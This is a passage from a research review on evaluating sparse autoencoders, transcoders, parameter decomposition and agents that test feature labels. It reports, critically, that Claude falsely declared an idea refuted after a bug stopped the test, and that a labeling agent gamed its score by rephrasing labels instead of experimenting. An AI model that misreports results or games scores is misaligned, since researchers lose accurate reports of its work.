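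score = r·v + f·‖v‖²

where r is again the leftover. This measures how much of the latent's direction would be missing if the latent were removed. In the example above, the score is 1.5 for dog and 0 for wolf, so wolf goes. The method removed about a third of the active latents and required no retraining.

The refinement has limits that F1 doesn't measure. Removing latents can improve precision but cannot recover a feature that the encoder missed, such as grass. It also leaves every direction in the dictionary unchanged, so it cannot raise the MCC. The score of 0.989 is higher than the linear classifiers' 0.97, so the classifiers' score was not an upper limit. The classifiers detect each feature separately, while the refinement can account for whatever else is active.

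Two groups of agents built on Claude found different solutions, which is mildly encouraging if the worry is that copies of one model will all produce the same ideas. But both solutions correct the encoder's first estimate, and both groups were improving the same score on the same data. Neither group had a reason to test whether activations are sums of separate directions, because in this synthetic data they are.

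### A test that tested nothing

Chanin also describes a sprint in which a bug in Claude's code kept the experiment from testing the idea. Claude confidently declared that the idea didn't work. When Chanin suggested checking whether the code was actually running, Claude found the bug and repeated the sprint.

This kind of error is bad for a research program that relies on refutations, because an agent may report that nothing changed as a finding when the test was broken. A broken attempt to improve a score usually leaves the score where it was, and nobody builds on it. But a test that never applied a change will seem to refute the claim that the change helps, and one that never touched a circuit will seem to confirm that the circuit does nothing else. Agents could catch many such cases by first checking that the intervention changed something, but Claude did not do this until Chanin prompted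 it.

Chanin found Claude overconfident about results, slow to consider other explanations, and inclined to keep building on whatever had worked first. Chanin had to push it toward different ideas, and suspected that the reports of earlier sprints were anchoring it. Two proposed remedies were to hide those reports from the agent and to generate ideas in a separate session.

Newer models still have trouble interpreting results. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agent configurations, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each agent had to find the latent among 131,072 that best matched a concept, such as Portuguese text, by writing its own test passages and observing which latents responded. The agents were good at designing contrasts that ruled out false candidates. On separating the concept from similar-looking text, the best agent scored 93 out of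 100, compared with 99 for latents selected by experts. On steering the model's output toward the concept, the best agent scored 31, compared with 58 for the experts' latents. The paper reports that agents "frequently misinterpret experimental measurements". Designing a good test and interpreting its result correctly seem to be separate skills, and automated refutation requires both.

### Noise, overfitting and real models

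One commenter on Chanin's post objected that agents which optimize directly on an evaluation will often chase gains that are due to chance, because they can try far more ideas than people can, and the best of many noisy trials tends to look better than it is. The commenter had helped write *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), in which Google researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with a language model, to search through about 2,500 designs for probes. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations, here to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers attribute a large early improvement to "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to suit the score. On separate test data, the evolved designs improved less than the search had suggested, though the final one still cut the error from 3.5% to 2.5%. The team's remedies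 were to run each design with several seeds and to track measures that the search was not optimizing.

Chanin agreed that the Claude experiment probably had a lot of this too, but thought the work was worthwhile even if 90% of the findings were noise, as long as the rest contained a real insight. That is a reasonable defense of using agents to generate ideas, but it works less well for using them to judge ideas, since somebody still has to work out which 10% isn't noise.

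Random noise is not a convincing explanation for the headline result, though. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each standard design with five seeds, the spread in scores was too small to see on their plots for most designs. The rise in F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 is far larger than that spread. Noise could more easily account for the effect of a small ingredient like the extra weight on badly reconstructed examples, which Chanin calls a very minor improvement.

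Overfitting is a more serious possibility. Claude could not have tuned the autoencoder to particular examples, because the software can generate fresh activations without limit. But every example came from one artificial world, with one hierarchy and one pattern of correlations, and Chanin suspects that Claude adapted too closely to it. Which design does best can depend on that world's properties. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied them one at a time, Matryoshka autoencoders usually stayed ahead on F1 and MCC, but the oldest and simplest design had the best MCC when feature strengths were more variable. Training choices also affect the ranking. Korznikov and colleagues, using their own settings and a related measure of recovery, ranked Matryoshka last of four designs on the same benchmark.

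Chanin planned to build a suite of synthetic worlds to check for overfitting. Bussmann suggested also having another Claude search for worlds in which the new methods fail or do worse than the baselines. This proposal comes closest in the episode to the hoped-for use of automated labor, because the second agent would be rewarded for refuting the first. Each trial takes only minutes, and the results could be checked against the known features. Bussmann added that the search would need reasonable constraints. Without them, the second agent could win by making so many features active at once that no method could recover them. Deciding which worlds are reasonable requires some idea of what real networks are like, so the search would still depend on human judgment about the ontology.

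Chanin tested the new design on a real language model using SAEBench, but the results were not decisive. The correction step seemed to break at a strength of 0.3, which had worked best on synthetic data, and at lower strengths Chanin could not distinguish its effect from noise. Different SAEBench scores also moved in opposite directions. Chanin estimates that properly evaluating a single change can easily cost over $1,000 in computing, which is plausible given the figures for random baselines. At $24 for a 12-hour training run, $1,000 buys about 40 autoencoders, enough to compare two designs at four levels of sparsity with five seeds each. It costs much less to detect that a random dictionary scores suspiciously well than to detect that one good dictionary is slightly better than another.

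The failure at 0.3 could be evidence against the picture of sparse linear features, since the method works very well on synthetic activations built that way but fails on activations from a real model. However, a setting tuned on one synthetic dataset could also fail because of a difference in scale or unstable training. Telling these explanations apart would take careful follow-up work that Chanin did not have the resources to do.

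### A search without known features

A later project gave agents a similar task on real activations. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sakana AI system, released in October, that runs many coding agents in parallel. One of its five main test tasks was to improve sparse autoencoders. The agents worked with activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and had 4,096 latents, with a target of either 32 or 128 active at a time.

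With no true features to compare against, the task needed another objective, and Lange and colleagues chose reconstruction at fixed sparsity. For each model, the score was the average of

log(error of the best reference autoencoder / error of the new one)

and the lower of the two models' averages counted. The references were standard designs trained on the same data. To qualify, a new design also had to use at least 5% of its latents, and its reconstructions had to preserve the language model's ability to predict text almost as well as the references did.

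The system has safeguards against both weaknesses that Chanin noticed. One agent writes a falsifiable hypothesis and the checks it must pass, and a separate agent runs the experiment. For autoencoders, the checks include resetting or scrambling what the autoencoder has learned and confirming that its outputs change, which would expose some tests that don't actually measure the autoencoder. The system can also clear the agents' memory at intervals, so that old results don't bias new ideas.

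Lange and colleagues highlight a run in which Claude Opus 5 designed a sparse autoencoder that encodes an activation in two rounds, with the second working on what the first left over, and then makes four learned corrections. The design's reconstruction error on held-out data was 28.8 to 53.8% lower than the references', but training took about 40 times as long. It did worse on one SAEBench test, which switches off latents linked to one concept and checks that classifiers for other concepts still work. The team concludes that the better reconstruction does not establish better interpretability, and the task's rules barred agents from claiming that their features were human-interpretable.

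That restraint looks right, because repeated rounds on the leftover and several learned corrections closely resemble the changes that, on synthetic data, made Chanin's autoencoders explain more variance but track the true features less well. Opus 5 may have found a better dictionary or a more elaborate way to exploit overlaps between directions, and the reconstruction score would rise either way. The test on which it scored worse doesn't settle which happened, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concludes that this test should not be used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. Training the new design on SynthSAEBench would be more informative, and would take about 13 hours even at 40 times the usual 20 minutes.

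### What synthetic features can refute

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard. They argue that if an autoencoder design can't find sparse linear features in data built from such features, it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing the test shows only that the design would find sparse linear features if they were there. A network could store its knowledge in some other way, and an excellent autoencoder could still split its activations into features that look neat but are wrong.

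Failure on synthetic data shows that a design would fail on a real model only if the data is no harder than real activations in other respects, and nobody knows whether that is true. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they have no way to know the right number of features, or how strong the correlations and hierarchy should be. They estimate that features in their synthetic data overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. If the real model has far fewer features, a design that fails their test might still do well on it.

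They also draw a stronger conclusion than the test supports. They write that the bottleneck lies in the autoencoders and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis", because autoencoders fall short even on data made of linear features. This shows that autoencoders have a problem of their own, but not that it is the only problem. Autoencoders could fail on a real network both because their encoders are poor and because the network isn't made of linear features.

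The benchmark offers indirect evidence about real networks, because several patterns seen in language models also appear in its synthetic data. For example, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on tests of their latents despite mediocre reconstruction, while matching pursuit autoencoders reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. We would expect such similarities if real activations were structured like the synthetic ones, but other structures might produce the same patterns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest testing this by generating synthetic data under rival hypotheses and comparing how autoencoders behave on each dataset. Under one rival hypothesis, a feature is a curve or surface instead of a single direction, as when a network arranges the days of the week in a circle. An autoencoder could have an accurately labeled latent for each day without showing that the days form a circle.

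Agents could do much of this work, since they could build many such worlds and train many autoencoders on them. People would first have to decide how to score a dictionary when the true units are not directions, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call challenging for curves and surfaces. People would also have to choose which patterns from real language models a world must reproduce before an autoencoder's success on it counts as evidence.

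## An audit of the scores used to rank sparse autoencoders

Researchers who compare dictionaries for a real language model don't know its true features, so they rely on indirect scores, often the ones in SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026 by Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audits that benchmark. If agents are going to compare thousands of rival decompositions, they will use scores like these to choose the best ones.

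The audit covers the six tests that aim to measure overall quality. Three of them are the label score, sparse probing and RAVEL, the test that edits Paris into Japan. The other three are:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), the test from the random-weight comparison in which researchers try to remove a profession classifier's gender bias, here by switching off N latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Researchers train a separate classifier for each of several professions and switch off the N latents that matter most to one of them. The score is the accuracy this classifier loses, minus the average loss of the others.
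- sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5.

For SCR and TPP, N runs from 2 to 500, and "TPP top-50" means TPP with N = 50.

### Noise in a single score

Chanin first ran every test five times on one published autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, for example, which latents a test samples, so any spread in the scores is noise. For sae-probes the standard deviation was about 0.2% of the mean. For TPP it was between 3% and 39%, depending on N. Results were similar for three other autoencoders, two of them from different model families.

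Chanin uses this spread to calculate a minimum reliable difference, the gap between the scores of two autoencoders, each scored once, that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. If a single score has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation √2·s. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, so Chanin multiplies √2·s by 2.78, from the t-distribution, instead of the usual 1.96, which gives about 3.93s.

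| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

A rival autoencoder would need a label score of 0.855 to beat this one reliably, which is a realistic target. On TPP top-50, it would need 0.177, nearly double this one's score.

Averaging several runs of the test lowers the minimum gap that counts. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.3s with three runs per autoencoder and 1.5s with five. The audit's text gives 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from the formula and would make small gaps look more reliable than they are. For a gap of 0.01 to count, the label score needs three runs per autoencoder and TPP top-50 needs about 35.

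These figures apply to two trained autoencoders, but researchers usually want to compare two training methods. Training with a new seed produces a somewhat different dictionary, which adds noise that rerunning the test on the same autoencoders can't measure.

### Picking the best of many

The minimum reliable difference is meant for a single comparison planned in advance, but agents make it easy to try 100 variants and keep the best. If all 100 are equally good and the noise follows a normal distribution, the highest score will be, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For the label score, that would lift the winner by 0.010, from 0.839 to 0.849. For TPP top-50, it would lift the winner by 0.053, from 0.094 to 0.147, a 56% increase due entirely to noise. The best and worst scores will typically be about 5 standard deviations apart, so an agent that compared those two variants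 would usually find a "reliable" difference between equally good designs.

The inflation depends more on how noisy the score is than on how many variants the agents try. It grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. A search through 10,000 variants would inflate the label score by only about 0.015, but the noisier TPP top-50 by 0.081.

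Repeated seeds largely fix this. If an agent rescores the TPP winner with five new seeds, the average will fall back to about 0.094, give or take 0.009. That average has to exclude the original score, because the variant was selected for that score.

A related problem is that a variant may happen to suit the datasets in the test. Held-out data fix this. With sae-probes, an agent could choose a winner on 60 of the 113 datasets and report its score on the other 53. SCR and TPP have only two datasets each, so there is little to hold out.

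Neither remedy helps if a score goes up when dictionaries get worse. Extra seeds would then make the wrong answer more precise, and an agent that optimized the score would produce steadily worse dictionaries.

### Scores that measure the wrong thing

To look for scores like that, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, of five designs at seven levels of sparsity, on SynthSAEBench data, where the true features are known. Chanin then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. One probing task might be to tell from a few latents whether feature 1,347 is active. A good test should rank the autoencoders in roughly the same order as at least one of the benchmark's true measures, MCC (which compares directions) or F1 (which compares activity). Chanin measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

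Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the dictionary had room for. It was less useful near the top of the scale. With 16 latents, almost every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better dictionaries tended to score lower. Even at N = 10, the standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true features. TPP at N = 10 had no correlation with MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1.

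The often-cited label score can't be checked this way because synthetic features have no meaning for a language model to describe. RAVEL can't be checked this way either, because it needs a real language model.

Chanin also tracked the scores while four autoencoders were being trained on activations from Gemma-2-2B. TPP fell during training for all four when N was 50 or more, and SCR fell for two at N = 10. Chanin considers a falling score a clear sign of a bad test because it implies that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

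That is usually fair, but it assumes that training improves the dictionary. Training optimizes reconstruction, and on synthetic data some changes that improved reconstruction made the features worse, so a falling score could in principle be correct. SCR can't be defended this way, because it also ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones. The evidence on TPP at large N is more mixed. At N = 500 it fell throughout training on the real model, but on synthetic data its correlation with MCC was 0.60. That figure is hard to trust, because the correlation was even higher (0.71) when the test used features that the dictionary was too small to hold, which suggests that TPP responds to how features blend together. Chanin recommends dropping both tests, and the evidence supports this at their standard settings.

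Dropping SCR and TPP weakens an earlier finding but doesn't overturn it. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five SAEBench tests, including SCR and TPP. The Matryoshka autoencoders' lead on the other three (sparse probing, RAVEL and a test for absorbed latents) still stands.

### Telling close variants apart

Most proposed improvements to autoencoders are small. To see which scores can detect a small change, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each, and scored nine snapshots of every run. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated the share of total variance that lay between the four versions rather than between seeds or snapshots. In simulations of pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

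Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. Three measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score. The label score reached 16%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence that it can distinguish the versions.

RAVEL's place on the list is doubtful. The simulation treated all the scores as independent, but a new training seed can shift every snapshot of a run together. RAVEL's score varied about as much between seeds (26% of the variance) as between versions (25%). In a standard analysis of variance on the seed averages, its F ratio is below 3, short of the 4.1 required for significance at the 5% level. The F ratios for the two sae-probes scores are roughly 7 to 10.

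In other cases the 20% rule is too strict, because it counts steady change during training as noise. TPP top-500 had a share of only 5%, yet all three seeds ranked the four versions in nearly the same order. This consistency doesn't show that the score ranks better versions higher.

The choice of score therefore matters a lot when the candidates are similar. The rankings from different scores had an average correlation of 0.44 across the four clearly different autoencoders that Chanin had followed through training, but 0.08 across the four similar versions. An agent that could choose the score after seeing the results could probably find one that favored its preferred version.

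Apart from the reconstruction measures, sae-probes is the most reliable score in the audit, but it can't detect latents that have the wrong direction. In one check, Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder so that each latent was active at the same times as before but had another latent's direction. The sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and the label score at 0.790, because neither depends on the decoder. RAVEL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR's fell from 0.21 to zero.

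Agents could repeat this audit on any new score, and the main cost would be computing. Chanin's reported experiments took roughly 700 to 850 hours on an Nvidia H100, mostly to score snapshots. At an assumed $3 an hour, that comes to $2,100 to $2,550. Chanin estimates that the whole project, including exploratory runs, used two to three times as much computing time.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

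A better way of scoring sparse autoencoders would not settle whether they are the right tool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, describe the parts, and test the descriptions. When a test fails, either the description or the way the network was split may be wrong. Comparing different ways of splitting the same network could help show which.

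A sparse autoencoder can reveal what information is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. It usually takes the input x of an MLP, the part of a layer that contains the neurons, and predicts the MLP's output:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in·x + b_in) + b_out

TopK keeps only the K largest numbers, as before. A latent now reads from one direction and writes to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also write to the outputs of later layers.

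Parameter decomposition splits the weights themselves. The leading version is VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C·v_Cᵀ + Δ

Each piece measures how far the input lies along v and adds that much of u to the output. For every token, a second network estimates which pieces the model needs. Training then switches off combinations of the other pieces, wholly or partly, and penalizes any change in the model's final output. Some combinations are random, and an adversary picks others to change the output as much as possible. Training also pushes down the number of pieces needed. The finished decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and an average token needed 205 of them.

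The adversary is meant to stop a method from inventing a separate piece for every context and marking only that one as needed, which would reproduce the output without revealing anything about how the model works. VPD requires the pieces marked as unneeded to be harmless even when they are partly on. Thousands of overlapping pieces for special contexts would fail this requirement because their effects would add up and spoil the output.

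The two methods overlap. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a form of parameter decomposition, with its reading directions as the v's and its writing directions as the u's.

### Comparing the rivals

The best direct test of sparse autoencoders against transcoders uses a model with known parts. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which can be active for any token, so its output is a sum of 8 known vectors. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents, and found the latent closest to each neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random directions would score about 0.23.

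The task was reasonable for the autoencoder. By a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, it needed a small multiple of 8 × ln(8,192/8) ≈ 55 dimensions, and it had 256. A stronger objection is that the transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tried transcoders with other values of K and other sparsity rules, and these also did better in every comparison. With K = 4, for example, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. This answers part of the objection, but ordinary MLPs have many more neurons active at once, so a sparse transcoder may suit them less well.

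Results from ordinary models show the same pattern, but less dramatically. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports that in matched tests on an image generator, at equal sparsity, transcoders predicted MLP outputs about as accurately as autoencoders rebuilt them, or slightly more accurately. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) cites an earlier finding that transcoder latents also get higher label scores on average.

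Whether transcoders beat plain neurons depends on the score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a ready-made decomposition, the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token. On Gemma 3 4B, transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately, but neurons better preserved the model's predictions once a trained linear map corrected their combined output. Without that correction, neurons did worse on both measures. On the 113 probing tasks that sae-probes uses, neurons equaled or beat all eight transcoders tested.

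That last result should reduce confidence in probing more than it raises confidence in neurons, because a unit can get an excellent probing score while mostly responding to something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. Classifiers that used neurons detected these phrases with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. Yet the text that activated the chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas the strongest-activating text for transcoder latents contained it 76% of the time.

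They also found that the two decompositions partly overlap. In late layers, over half of all transcoder activity came from latents that closely matched a single neuron, and these latents were also the most likely to reappear when the transcoder was retrained. This gives some support to Cammarata's case for neurons, though such latents were rare in early layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on their four-layer model. They write that no straightforward like-for-like comparison exists, because a VPD piece belongs to one weight matrix, an ordinary transcoder latent to one layer, and a cross-layer latent to several. They therefore counted active parts in three ways, and VPD preserved the model's predictions better under all three. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on the output of each layer. When the team trained the transcoders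 with VPD's objective, VPD's clear lead disappeared.

| Test | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Added prediction error, conditions as in transcoder's training | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Added prediction error, conditions changed | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| Parts with several matches in a decomposition eight times larger | 57% | 2.7% |
| Similarity between training seeds | 0.81 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

In the top two rows, the team replaced all four MLPs at once. Each replacement received either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained for one condition did well in it and very badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that such transcoders learn to compensate for particular errors instead of imitating the MLP. That seems right, but the test also suits VPD, whose training exposes it to many partial replacements.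 VPD's own output stayed fairly close to the original model's when an adversary had 20 steps to find a damaging combination of "unneeded" pieces, but not when the adversary had 160.

The stability result favors transcoders only if they are trained in the usual way, layer by layer. When they are trained with VPD's objective, their similarity between seeds falls to 0.44. The team is unsure how much weight stability deserves, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

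None of these scores is fair to every method. Accuracy on a layer's activations favors autoencoders and transcoders, which are trained for it. Accuracy on the final output favors VPD and can hide omissions. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if two mechanisms do the same job, a method that minimizes the number of parts is rewarded for dropping one of them. In a toy model built to contain such duplicates, the decomposition missed many of them. Tests of meaning also depend on how researchers choose to define "active". Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to spot the odd one out among passages that activated a part, and VPD became competitive with ordinary transcoders only after they ignored parts with an estimated importance below 0.1.

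Models with known parts are the most promising place to compare the methods. Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 versions of their model, and researchers could compare the reading and writing directions of VPD's pieces with those of the neurons, as they did for the transcoder. None of these papers reports a comparison run by agents, although one may exist elsewhere. Agents could train all three methods on all 35 models, with several seeds each to average out the noise. The method that came closest to neurons would still score highest, and proponents of the rival methods disagree, among other things, about whether neurons are the right units in an ordinary model.

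## Agents that try to break the labels given to features

Researchers can test a latent's label without first settling whether latents are the right units. A label such as "recorded evidence" predicts which passages will and won't activate the latent, so an agent can write new passages to test that prediction. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of labels, far more than anyone will check by hand.

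Many labels come from Delphi, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the library, which calculates two main label scores. Detection tests whether a model can use the label to pick out the passages that activate the latent, and fuzzing tests whether it can tell if highlighted tokens are the ones responsible for the activation.

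EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that should match most activating text and exclude non-activating text. Its example is a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" would match all the activating text but also much that is non-activating, while "stop after don't" would match only activating text but miss many cases.

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels by hand for the first 50 latents in a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and published the results in 2026. They rejected 19 of the 50:

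- Seven labels were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates the latent, when the latent is better explained by what it makes the model write next.
- Two were factually wrong. One said "short substrings" for a latent that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- Three were too unclear or wordy to be useful.

Without the last group, 16 labels were wrong or misleading about the latent. Fifty latents is a small sample, so the failure rate for the whole dictionary could plausibly be from about 26% to 52%.

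### Four ways to test a label

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these failures, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It collects passages on which the latent is strongly and weakly active, looks up which words the latent makes more likely, and forms a hypothesis. It can test the hypothesis in four ways:

- **Positive testing.** The agent writes passages that should activate the latent.
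- **Negative testing.** It writes passages that should not.
- **Contrastive testing.** It writes pairs of passages that differ only in the element named by the hypothesis.
- **Break testing.** It writes awkward cases designed to make the hypothesis fail.

For example, one latent seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos to test whether the word alone was enough to activate the latent. It wasn't, and the agent concluded that the latent responds to recorded evidence.

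This test worked because the agent chose negative examples that resembled the activating passages. Random passages rarely mention videos, so the label "video" would have separated them from the activating passages about as well as the correct label. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) reports more generally that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and that negative sentences similar to the activating ones are better at falsifying them.

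The agent corrected some of Delphi's mistakes. For example, Delphi had labeled one latent as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent found that the latent responds to nouns related to television. Overall, though, the agent's labels did not score better than Delphi's. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared the two methods on 27 latents, and asked interpretability researchers to label the same latents using Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting and steering latents.

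| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The embedding score compares numerical representations of the label and the passages, so no language model has to apply the label. The experts almost matched the others on it. Their deficit comes from the two scores in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to use the label to make predictions. (The post's opening summary compares the experts' detection score with the other methods' averages, which makes a gap of 14 to 16 points look like 24 to 26.)

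### Whether the dictionary sets the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that these scores have an upper limit, which the dictionary may set. A latent that mixes several concepts, or covers only part of one, has no clean one-sentence description. If that is why the agent didn't improve on Delphi, its failure is evidence against the dictionary. They call this evidence weak, and I think the experts' results make it weaker.

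A ceiling would explain why the experts did no better than Delphi, but not why they did so much worse. The post suggests they did worse because they also tried to cover the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of a latent's activations and look much noisier than the clean examples at the top. This made their labels longer and more qualified, and the scoring model struggled to apply them.

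One latent shows this especially clearly. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which also included "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A scorer applying both labels correctly would accept every "so far" passage under either one, so the experts' label could score lower only because of passages that contained one of the other phrases but did not activate the latent. Those passages would have to make up over a third of the test to explain the drop. That is very unlikely for such uncommon phrases, so the scorer must have misapplied the experts' label.

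The scores for simple latents support the same conclusion. In five of the 27 latents, a single token accounted for at least half of all activation. The agent averaged 91.6% on these five, and the experts averaged 70.0%. The dictionary can't have caused that gap, because the agent's score shows that short, predictive labels existed.

The experts labeled one latent as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and the label scored 30.5% on detection. A scorer that couldn't use the label should have scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Either the scorer applied the label backwards or the label was wrong about much of the latent's activity, although the post says the label was accurate in manual tests.

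Scores fall as latents become less tied to one token, which is the best evidence that the dictionary limits the scores. For the five most diffuse latents, even the best of the three labels averaged only 76.7%. But a weak scorer would produce the same trend, because a language model can check for a particular word more easily than for an abstract pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, identify this as a general problem with label scores, which depend on both the quality of the latent and the abilities of the models that write and apply the label.

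There is also some direct evidence that better labeling helps. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026) describes agents that refine labels by running experiments on new text. On hard-to-interpret latents, the agents predicted activity 7.7% more accurately than existing methods did. One latent that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to conceptual parallelism. At least some of the apparent limit on interpreting latents therefore came from the labeling.

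Researchers could test the two explanations with fairly little work by keeping the 81 labels from the comparison and having people or a stronger model apply them to the same passages. If the experts' labels then scored much better, the original scorer was the problem. If every label still scored badly on the diffuse latents, the dictionary would look more suspect. Without a control like this, an agent's failure to label a latent is weak evidence that the latent is the wrong unit.

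### How the score shaped the search

The agent's reward also affected which experiments it ran. On the latent with the nonstandard grammatical words, it tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then rephrased its label 45 times to try to gain 2%, without running another experiment. In several other runs, it found a correct explanation partway through and then revised it into a worse one.

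The agent's use of the steering tool shows the effect of the reward most clearly. Parkhamchuk and Payne had built the tool for latents that are best explained by their effect on the model's output, about 15% of those they examined. The agent could strengthen or weaken a latent and see how the text changed, but it rarely did so because describing such effects did not improve the detection or fuzzing score. The experts labeled one of these latents as anticipating a next word related to applications. Their label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input, which the post considers wrong, scored 85.5%.

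As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. The researchers conclude that every approach they tried drifted toward gaming the score. The agent had no publication incentives, as human researchers do, but the scoring rule alone was enough to make it mostly polish explanations, even though it had good tools for refuting them.

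Changing the scoring rule might help. Paulo and colleagues had already proposed intervention scoring, which tests whether a label describes what happens when researchers intervene on the latent. They found that it explains latents that other scores miss. Including that score in the reward would have given the agent a reason to use the steering tool, and harder negative examples would have given it a reason to look for counterexamples to broad labels.

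Other groups have built similar agents. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces one-pass labeling with an agent that tests its explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which compares rival hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 matched controls, then ranks the hypotheses on seven scores. InterpAgent can also use steering, but steering does not affect the ranking by default.

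InterpAgent can also decline to choose a single label. For one latent, "coding snippets and equations" and a description involving medical research both did well, so the agent reported that the latent had more than one meaning. This is useful information about a dictionary, and an agent that must return one label would leave it out.

The main evidence that InterpAgent's refinement improves labels is less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined label ranked first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the ranking compared one original label with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would rank first 80% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4o mini's refinements did worse than chance, and the other two models' did about as well as chance. A better test would compare only the final label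 with the original, on passages that neither had influenced.

### The price of testing

Parkhamchuk and Payne spent between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. At that rate, testing the labels of all 16,384 latents in their dictionary would cost roughly $6,400 to $27,900. Testing a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the size used in some of the other studies, would cost $51,000 to $223,000.

InterpAgent is much cheaper. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured a cost of about $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o mini and estimated $0.12 with the most expensive model they considered. At those rates, the smaller dictionary would cost between $100 and $2,000. Writing a label in one pass cost only $0.0002, so by their count, testing and refining it cost about 34 times as much.

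Labeling is also getting easier. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a label directly from a latent's decoder direction, without first collecting passages that activate the latent. This speeds up the production of explanations as well, which is the other half of the amplification worry. Korznikov and colleagues found that a latent can have an accurate label even if its direction is mostly random, so as a new control, researchers should check what the model writes when given a random direction.

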